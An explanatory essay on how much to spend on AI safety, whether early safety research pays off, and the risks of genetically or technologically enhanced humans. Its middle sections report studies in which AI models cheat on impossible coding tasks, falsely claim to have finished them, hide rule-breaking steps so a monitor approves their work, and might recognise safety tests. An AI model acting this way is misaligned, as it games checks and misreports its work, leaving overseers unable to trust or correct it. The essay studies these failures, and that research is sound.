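The 87.5% figure depends on the assumption that satisfaction keeps rising without limit as people get richer. Most economists' estimates suggest that it levels off. *The AI Dilemma*, an online summary of an earlier paper by Jones, gives an example in which a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. On one common curve, a year of life with unlimited wealth would then be worth less than seven on the same scale. People whose satisfaction levels off in this way would gain little from a boom and could lose everything through extinction. Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up almost all consumption to protect them. If no protection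 were available, the planner would allow the AI to be built only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%.

That last result depends on the odd assumption that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive (ln C = 10.76), as though a person could live on a dollar or so a year. If the multiple were 100, the planner would accept a risk of about 6%. The willingness to pay to avoid a 10% risk is less sensitive to the multiple, and would fall only from 87.5% to about 77%.

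### A cheaper package

A more modest calculation comes from Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They propose that the US government spend less than $400 billion over a decade on measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume that this would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and work out the benefit as follows:

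1. The catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit may not come until the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7% a year leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

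The package passes the cost-benefit test even though Shulman and Thornley choose pessimistic values at almost every step. They leave out the argument from future generations because it would also justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject.

Only up to $10 billion of their total is for AI safety and governance, so the total supports AI safety spending less than it seems to. By their figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. This standard is much easier to meet than Jones's, but it justifies only about $1 billion a year, which is less than philanthropists may give in 2026.

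### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured how much spending lowers the risk, yet whether the spending passes a cost-benefit test can depend on it. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $2.2 million for each American life it is expected to save. In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $25 million for each life. At the usual value of $10 million per life, Shulman and Thornley's package passes and Jones's spending fails. To estimate how much the spending would lower the risk, Jones chose values that seemed reasonable to him. Shulman and Thornley imagined a large set of worlds like ours and judged that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

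The recommended spending also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Jones assumes that the first dollar achieves only slightly more than the second. If returns are logarithmic, as they may be in research, the first dollars achieve far more than later ones. A small research budget could then be worthwhile even when the best budget under Jones's model is zero.

"Mitigation" also covers much more than research. Most of the 4% of GDP that Americans lost to Covid was economic activity they gave up, and very little was spending on vaccine research. For AI, mitigation could include inspections, better computer security, or delaying the release of a powerful system. *The AI Dilemma* tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from a deployed AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and in most of its cases the pause does more harm than good because it postpones growth. A government that accepted one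 of Jones's percentages would still have to decide how much of the money to spend on research.

A small field also couldn't absorb such sums quickly. One percent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year, or roughly $250 million for each of the 1,100 or so people that McAleese counted in AI safety. Jones's model leaves out the years needed to train researchers and find useful projects for them. Computing power is the only thing safety researchers could buy on this scale, and they would compete for it with the companies that build the most capable models.

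Those companies do not bear most of the risk they create, so Jones thinks they will almost certainly do too little about it if left alone. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

### A third of research budgets

Another approach is to fix safety's share of AI research spending, so that the amount grows with the industry. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

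That third would pay for work to make AI systems more reliable, for example by finding out how they reach their decisions or stopping them from producing false but convincing answers. It would also pay for work that helps people govern AI and limit the damage when something goes wrong, such as tests for dangerous abilities and defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Reducing bias and reflecting the values of different populations also count, so a company could meet the target without spending the full third on preventing extinction.

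Bengio and colleagues give no calculation for the one-third figure. They justify it by the high stakes and by an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They call a third comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, although it would leave up to twice as much for everything else. They also admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the main problems in time.

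A fixed share has practical advantages over a percentage of GDP, because it doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability of extinction and safety research keeps pace when capability budgets grow. But it can be wasteful, because the share stays the same whether or not researchers have good ideas to spend it on. It also gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

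A company can give more of its computing power to safety by taking it from customers or from capability research. The economist Li Gan compares these two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

Gan's numbers are for one scenario, based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project. A company starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. Gan took as given a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this period, and also tried 25%.

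If the chips for safety research come from those serving customers, customers get less service but new capabilities arrive on schedule. Taking the chips from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new danger but also means people live with each dangerous system for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when it finishes.

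Gan supposes that a regulator will let customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the company increases safety research by a constant amount within that limit, its share of computing power can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. If the company does more of the safety research early, starting with over a third of its computing power, the chance falls to 51%. In the version where the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Early research works better because its discoveries protect against every later danger, and because customers give up less while the models are not yet very good. Letting the company cut capability research as well would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

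One of Gan's plans initially resembles the one-third proposal. Safety research starts with 25.8% of computing power, about a third of what safety and capability research use together. Its share drops back to 5% once the AI has made 30% of its progress. Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 52%. If safety research kept a one-third share throughout, and the computing power were taken from customers' services, customers would lose about 25% of those services instead of 11.5%.

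With small budgets, the best source of extra safety computing depends on how much of the company's computing power customers could use once capability research finishes and frees its chips. If they could use more than 63.5%, delaying that research would deprive them of a lot, and taking the computing from them directly loses less value. Below 63.5%, slowing capability research loses less. The threshold varies widely with how quickly extra service becomes less valuable to customers. It is about 37% if the value never falls, and 240% or far more if it falls quickly. If the threshold is above 100%, the computing should always come from capability research.

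Capability research should also give up computing power to safety work, however much customers can use, if it starts with more than about 64% of the total. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes serving free users and the company's own use of its models, so capability research's share may be below 64%.

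Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the fall from 75% to 51% is not evidence that such research works. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends when the AI reaches its final level. In one variation where the danger continues, a constant plan with the same limit on lost services leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

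Any rule about shares also requires someone to check how companies use their chips. Gan reports that Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool, and that its estimate that safety gets about 6% of research computing comes from rough labels for one week in 2026. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, but the accord sets no amount of computing power for safety. In Gan's simulations, a regulator gains more from knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities than from knowing how productive that work is, but companies' current records are too crude to show either.

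## Is it useful to study such minds before they exist?

Every budget in the previous section rests on the assumption that safety research done now will still be useful when a superintelligence arrives. Sceptics have long doubted this, because nobody knows how such a machine will work and a theory developed in advance may not fit it. Later researchers will also have better tools and real systems to test.

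### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who built AI at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this argument. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". If people colonise Mars, overcrowding and pollution may one day kill some of them, but Ng saw no productive way to work on that yet. He thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Translation programs had been trained on far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people, so he concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

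Ng added in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, a written answer to the same question, that such fears were already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" when they should have been worrying about jobs. However, Fortune (2016) quotes him as saying, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this", although he did not want to sit on one himself.

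Ng's claim about dates looks weaker now than when he made it. He wrote that nearly all the value of deep learning came from data that people had labelled by hand, but today's leading models learn mostly from unlabelled text and then through reinforcement learning. He also wrote that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. If so, nobody can know that there is plenty of time, which weakens the case for waiting. But his other claim, that nobody can usefully work on a machine that doesn't exist, could be true however soon such a machine arrives.

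### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave three main reasons why it would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute.

Karnofsky began with the lack of experiments. Suppose the institute designed a superintelligence with a formal argument that its goals were "Friendly", and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked it. Karnofsky thought that switching the machine on would still end in disaster more than 90% of the time. The programmers might have formalised the wrong idea of safety, or the machine might have a false picture of the world. The plan would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", and complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

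Karnofsky next objected that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. An agent would instead calculate the best action and carry it out. He expected that advanced AI could work as a tool, and that people could use it to study safety so effectively that earlier theory would no longer matter.

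Finally, he doubted that superintelligence would arrive in one jump, and thought specialised AI might first change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He had once compared some of the institute's work to trying "to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

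The Facebook comparison came from a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute. In the transcript (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if its behaviour strayed from the norm. He conceded there was an "unknown gap" before anyone might need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the 2012 critique and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or had not yet been clearly answered in the institute's writing.

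Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described himself as an advocate of the work. His longer account from that year, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains that he had taken AI experts' silence as a sign that they had good objections. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people in the field, he found that most were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. He expected them to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it was well received, and he found none of the criticisms compelling. He also lost some confidence in tools, because reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools and deep learning made it hard to see how a program reached its answers.

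He discussed whether to wait in another 2016 essay, for the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell. By then he thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society within 20 years as much as the industrial revolution had. AI that arrived that soon would be more likely to resemble the AI of 2016, so research on existing methods would be more likely to apply to it. Researchers had also shown him concrete problems to work on, such as how to stop a program from tampering with its own reward signal. He still thought early work "could easily be futile", but he believed philanthropists were well placed to support a field for decades before it produced results. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the field's largest philanthropic funder.

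None of this answers Karnofsky's objection about experiments. He had come to believe that the danger was real and might be near, but neither belief is a reason to trust a theory that nobody can test.

### Reasons to start early

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, pointed to computer security for examples of research done well before it was needed. A covert channel lets a program leak information by a route never meant to carry messages, for example by keeping the processor busy and idle in a pattern that another program can detect. Researchers studied such channels successfully decades before anyone saw them used in practice. Cryptographers have also designed codes to withstand quantum computers that do not yet exist.

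These precedents are less encouraging than they look. Researchers studying covert channels already had computers on which several programs shared a processor, and cryptographers know a good deal from mathematics about what a quantum computer could do. Nobody had comparable knowledge of superintelligence. MIRI admitted that AI safety might not repeat these successes, but argued that people should do some basic research before ruling out the possibility.

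Because the design of highly capable agents was unknown, MIRI's researchers studied properties that people would want any such agent to have, for example keeping its goals while rewriting its own code. They built simple mathematical models that had this property and hoped the results would apply to many kinds of software.

Another reason to start early is that nobody knows when such minds will arrive. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be left. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Forecasts can also change quickly. Within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site,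 went from about 50 years away to about 5, so someone who had planned to start work 20 years ahead would have found only about 5 years left.

### Which work should come first?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work are more valuable when done early and which when done late. He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Somebody might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe, then learn that a different risk mattered more, that regulation would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought such specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

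He set four considerations against this:

- **Course setting.** If people are working on the wrong problem, the sooner somebody notices, the less effort they waste.
- **Self-improvement.** People who train early, and organisations that become efficient early, have more years in which to benefit.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people to the cause could bring in a hundred hours of work later.
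- **Serial depth.** Builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research likewise has to go through many stages in order. Hiring more people at the end cannot replace an early start.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew required a lead of only a couple of years. In a survey at the time, experts expected human-level AI around 2040, and leading AI researchers around 2050. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He still wanted some early technical research to find out whether the danger was credible, win academic respect and give a new movement something concrete to show.

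By this reasoning, early research could be worthwhile even if its results were wrong, as long as it attracted people who later did better work. The field has grown enormously since then, though progress in AI must have drawn in many of the newcomers. The same reasoning can too easily be used to defend poor research, because people can claim that almost any project helps build a field.

By March 2026 Ord was worried about the opposite mistake, that people already working on AI risk might be neglecting slow projects such as founding organisations or training students. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so a book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He guessed that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. He wrote this before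 METR found that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anyone who has since come to expect transformative AI sooner should be less willing to start slow projects.

### How the early ideas have held up

Researchers can now train and test systems that people in 2014 could only imagine, so they can check some of the early ideas.

MIRI warned that a program might work out that passing safety inspections would serve its goals, and so act to look safer than it was. This warning has held up well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues report in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat 45% of the time when a coding task is impossible, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These models were cheating on ordinary work, not on safety inspections, but the same habit would make an inspection unreliable.

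Safety researchers now measure this kind of behaviour routinely. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten forms of misalignment, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. People were writing about all three before 2015, but the public tests the paper names as examples are recent. The one for deception dates from 2025 and the one for harmful requests from 2024. Others built the tools after the early writers had described the problems, once there were models to try them on. This is roughly what we would expect from Ord's argument about nearsightedness.

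The idea that machines should learn human values has had a more mixed history. Developers now train models on people's ratings instead of writing goals by hand. The idea probably influenced this practice, since Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training, was already writing about such problems in blog posts that Karnofsky recommended in 2016. But the training rewards whatever people approve of, which is not always what is good for them. MIRI had foreseen a similar problem in its example of a machine that learns to produce smiling faces in front of a camera.

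Chen and colleagues' experiment used a modified form of Tallinn's tripwires. AI systems did the research while another AI system checked their code. The systems doing the research knew the monitor's rules, but one set of tests was kept secret from them, and the operating system blocked access to it. Checks of 1,601 research runs found cheating in 2.4%. In some of those cases, the AI had hidden a rule-breaking step so that the monitor would approve its method. MIRI had warned that a capable agent might look for loopholes in its restrictions.

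Researchers have largely given up trying to prove that a self-modifying machine would keep its goals, but the problem has returned because companies now use each generation of AI to help develop and test the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which one generation helps people judge whether its successor is secretly pursuing goals of its own. The result is a probability estimated from many experiments rather than a proof. MIRI also suggested using homotopy type theory, a branch of mathematics, to check software, but this theory plays hardly any part in making language models safe.

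Karnofsky's alternative also failed, because companies did not stop at tools. A program that works out what to do becomes an agent as soon as somebody lets it act on its answers, and customers will pay for that. He was more accurate in expecting that progress would be gradual and that AI could help with safety research.

On this record, the early researchers were better at predicting problems than at solving them. Some of the predictions may have made little difference, because anyone who trains models with rewards soon notices reward hacking. The warning about inspections was probably more valuable, since a developer who had not thought of it might trust a good result. The work also cost little, so a few useful warnings and some growth in the field could justify the expense even though the main research programme failed.

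### What can people leave to later AI?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a newer argument for waiting. According to this argument, there seems to be no reason to prepare for anything except misalignment, because no other preparation will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems for them.

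MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, chemists who search by hand today will affect only the years before then. Dangers from nanotechnology will probably come late enough that only a few people need to study them now. But MacAskill and Moorhouse would start work today on any problem that meets at least one of three conditions.

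The first reason to study such minds early is that the problem will arrive before AI that can solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. We could not expect a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because that group would own it.

The second is that the opportunity to solve the problem will pass too soon. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of having all of it, but once one of them had superintelligence, it would have no reason to share.

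The third argument is that early work would improve the help AI eventually provides. Collecting the right data could give AI a useful skill a few months sooner, and changing procurement rules could let officials use AI advisers in a crisis. Developers can also decide whether those advisers flatter politicians or challenge them.

Misalignment meets the first condition almost by definition, because nobody can safely rely on a superintelligence to establish its own trustworthiness. People would have to get help from weaker systems that they already had reason to trust. The test is less useful for choosing between projects, because many problems have some opportunity that will soon pass, and the test doesn't measure how much people would lose by missing it.

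### Can AI do the safety research?

Weaker systems have begun to provide this help. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each AI researcher used Claude Opus 4.8 to read the literature, propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour and use the score to plan its next attempt. Five worked in parallel on each form of misalignment for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it significantly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

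The best methods reduced all ten forms of misalignment, including on tests that the AI researchers had not trained for, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. AI researchers that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

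The comparison was unfair to the humans, who could not test and revise their ideas. The winning AI method was also the best of about 150, so luck raised its score. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run and a human cost $150. Excluding the chips used for training, five AI researchers working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours.

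Chen and colleagues chose problems for which good tests already existed. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that much of safety research lacks such tests. Capability researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again. Safety researchers cannot release a superintelligence to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People are often bad at such judgements. AI systems that learn from human approval may therefore, even without trying to deceive anyone, produce research that looks right to reviewers but contains the mistakes they tend to miss.

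Combining the evidence is also hard, because different tests can rely on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is one in ten billion. But suppose all ten rely on the model being unable to tell when it is being tested, and there is a 5% chance that it can tell and passes everything. Its chance of passing all ten is then at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make such errors more common, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots and can produce more research than people can check.

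*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied AI agents creating new benchmarks, also shows the need for human judgement. People still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas, and the agents were not good enough at finding cheating in a piece of research. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas did not help, but their AI researchers were improving scores on tests that people had already chosen, whereas the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to work out what to test.

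The case for waiting is now strong for research that AI may soon do much faster than people. Someone who spends this year designing a training method to make models less flattering will probably be overtaken by AI systems that try hundreds of methods in a few days. The case for waiting is much weaker for the work that those systems' research depends on, such as designing tests that a clever model can't game, learning how to check AI-written research, and deciding how much evidence a company needs before it releases a model. If people leave this work until AI can do it, they will have no good way to tell whether AI has done it well.

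Safety research is unlikely to keep pace with capability research, which has more of the quick, reliable feedback that makes work easy to automate. Waiting for AI to do the safety research also requires a period when AI is good enough to do it but not yet too dangerous to trust with it. In a fast intelligence explosion, that period might last only months, and companies would have to use their AI researchers for safety instead of making their next model more capable.

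## What are the risks of radically enhanced people, and who studies them?

People could also become superintelligent, at least in principle. The size of the danger depends on how much we can increase human intelligence, and our methods for doing that are much weaker than our methods for improving AI.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA. A company adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score, and the parents have the highest-scoring embryo implanted. Nobody alters its genes, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

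The average gain depends on the number of embryos and on how well the score predicts IQ:

gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × e(n).

15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves R² because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do. The last term, e(n), is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos is above the average one. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

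In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ once geneticists can predict it well. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an R² of 50%. Choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points. A blog post about the paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), compares this to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one. Choosing the best of a thousand would gain 24.3 points, so two average parents would have a child with an IQ of about 124, higher than roughly 95% of people but far below superintelligence.

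Real polygenic scores predict much less. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues applied the scores available at the time to embryos simulated from real people's genomes. Choosing the best of five embryos gained about 2.5 IQ points, which implies that the score had an R² of about 4%.

Scores have improved since then, though it is hard to say by how much. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) describes a model that Nucleus, an American start-up, released in September. Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and reported that it explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability. Among ten embryos, the company expects a gap of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest scores. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of one at random would gain about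 half of that, 7.2 points.

| Number of embryos | Shulman and Bostrom | Karavani and colleagues | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 |

The table shows average gains in IQ points. Figures that Karavani and colleagues and Nucleus did not report are calculated with the formula. Nucleus's claim is near the limit of what others think possible. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and found an upper bound of 6. On 11 September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would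 appeal.

*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested another cognitive score within families, but the researchers kept the algorithm secret for commercial reasons. The journal acknowledges in its *Editor's Note* that nobody can independently verify how much variation the score explains. One reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the details of the algorithm.

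Most couples would gain less than the table suggests, because many have fewer than five embryos and some embryos never lead to a birth. *Questions and answers on our paper*, by Karavani and colleagues, adds that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, and that selecting for several traits at once reduces the gain in each. Karavani and colleagues also found that, in families with an average of ten children, the child with the best genetic score for height grew up to be the tallest only a quarter of the time, and height is easier to predict than IQ.

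### Methods that could go further

Embryo selection would be much more powerful if scientists could repeat it without waiting for children to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, they would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and choose again. Each round might take six months or less. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten. Nobody knows what a 130-point gain would mean, because IQ tests compare living people and may not work for combinations of genes that no one has ever had.

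Nobody has yet made a baby from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells. Japanese researchers produced healthy, fertile mice from skin cells in 2016. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, gives 2033 as the median forecast for the first human birth by this method. Repeated rounds of embryo selection would weaken the genetic tie between parents and child, and could cause inbreeding unless many donors took part. Without eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

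Editing would change an embryo's genes directly. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui did this in 2018 to twin girls, hoping to make them immune to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. In June 2026, Tangermann reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026) that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Editing for intelligence is harder than editing for HIV resistance because thousands of variants each have a small effect. It also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence, while selection only requires variants that predict it. A variant can predict intelligence just because it usually appears alongside another that affects it, and editing the first would then do nothing. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, notes that almost all the variants in polygenic scores lie in stretches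 of DNA with no known function.

Brain implants are further along as medicine than as enhancement. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in September 2025 that 12 people had its device. For a healthy person, an implant has to beat a screen and keyboard by enough to justify brain surgery. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the brain also probably has bottlenecks that a faster connection would not remove, and each brain represents concepts in its own way, so nobody could simply download knowledge from one brain to another.

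Brain emulation is the furthest from working in people but has the greatest potential. In October 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain followed in April 2025. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A map of connections also leaves out much of what determines how strongly each cell affects the next, so it is not enough for an emulation. Researchers published a nearly complete map of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and decades later still could not reproduce all of the worm's behaviour on a computer.

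### More people who could cause a catastrophe

The best-known argument that cleverer people would be dangerous comes from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Causing great harm is easier than doing great good.
2. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups can build weapons capable of killing millions, and eventually perhaps of ending all worthwhile life on Earth.
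3. A few people will always want to use them.
4. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and allow more people to apply it.
5. It would therefore increase the risk of catastrophe, unless people became morally better as well.
6. Moral education works too slowly to keep up.
7. Altruism and the sense of fairness have a partly biological basis, so drugs or genetic methods could in principle strengthen them.

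Persson and Savulescu concluded that anyone who continues research on cognitive enhancement must also pursue research on moral enhancement. They thought effective moral enhancement was probably a long way off, and that this was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement for now. They granted that there were also reasons to support it, and did not try to decide which reasons were stronger.

The argument depends most on premises 3 and 4, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that everyone able to build a doomsday weapon has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it. With a thousand such people, the chance of disaster is about 0.1% a year. With a million, it is 63%. Halving each person's chance of using the weapon would lower that only to 39%, so moral enhancement would have to be extremely effective and reach almost everybody. Persson and Savulescu suggested that it should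 be compulsory if it ever became safe, but a government that could impose it would have a frightening amount of power over its citizens' minds.

The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton replied in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010) that Persson and Savulescu's argument undermines itself, because the moral enhancement they want would require large scientific advances that cognitive enhancement could help bring about. She also thought that they exaggerated the risks of faster science and undervalued its benefits, which might include the means of humanity's survival. Persson and Savulescu answered that even a very small risk of ending everything deserves special weight, whatever the ordinary benefits of science. This does not fully rebut Fenton, because some of the benefits she had in mind would protect against the same catastrophes. Whether faster science is dangerous depends on whether it helps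 attackers or defenders more, and neither side showed which.

John Harris, another philosopher, objected to the remedy. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) he argued that a person who cannot choose to do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, and that the freedom to do wrong is too valuable to give up. He also thought reasoning was the best moral enhancement available. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs that evidence and argument can correct, whereas a drug that dampened hostility might also dampen justified anger at injustice.

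Persson and Savulescu replied that kind people are no less free than cruel ones, so making someone kinder would not remove their freedom. This is a good answer if the treatment only gives people stronger reasons to act well, but it does not cover a treatment that makes certain acts impossible. Harris's point about reasoning is less convincing when applied to catastrophes, because someone who wants to kill millions may have no false beliefs that a better education could correct.

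Existing methods would add few dangerous experts. If parents chose the best of ten embryos for 1% of children, and Nucleus's figures were right, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 3%. If every child were selected this way, the share would rise more than fourfold, because a small shift in the average has a large effect at the extremes. Persson and Savulescu's argument would apply much more strongly to iterated selection.

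### A small group in control

D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that wealthy families can already pay for a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. An advantage of a few IQ points would not let them dominate anyone. But if it grew to 50 points, their children might fill most of the positions in science, finance and government, and their money would pay for the next generation's enhancements.

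An enhanced elite could exclude other people without being hostile to them. Allen Buchanan and three colleagues pointed out in *From Chance to Choice* (2000) that whether someone is disabled depends partly on what their society expects people to do. A person who cannot read manages well in a society without writing. If enhanced people redesigned jobs and institutions around their own abilities, today's healthy adults might struggle to take part.

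The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who are lucky in their talents should enjoy the rewards only on terms that also benefit the less fortunate. *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement* (de Araujo, 2020) applies this principle to enhanced people, who have done nothing to deserve a high IQ. Governments could follow it through taxes or by paying for everyone's access to enhancement, but only while the unenhanced majority still had enough power to insist on it.

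The extreme case is Bostrom's scenario of an uploaded person who keeps improving their own mind until nobody can stop them. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and could use that time to invent weapons or machines that nobody else understood. Bostrom called the result a "shriek", meaning that humanity reaches a posthuman future but realises only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In 2002 he listed this scenario first among the shrieks, ahead of a superintelligence with faulty goals.

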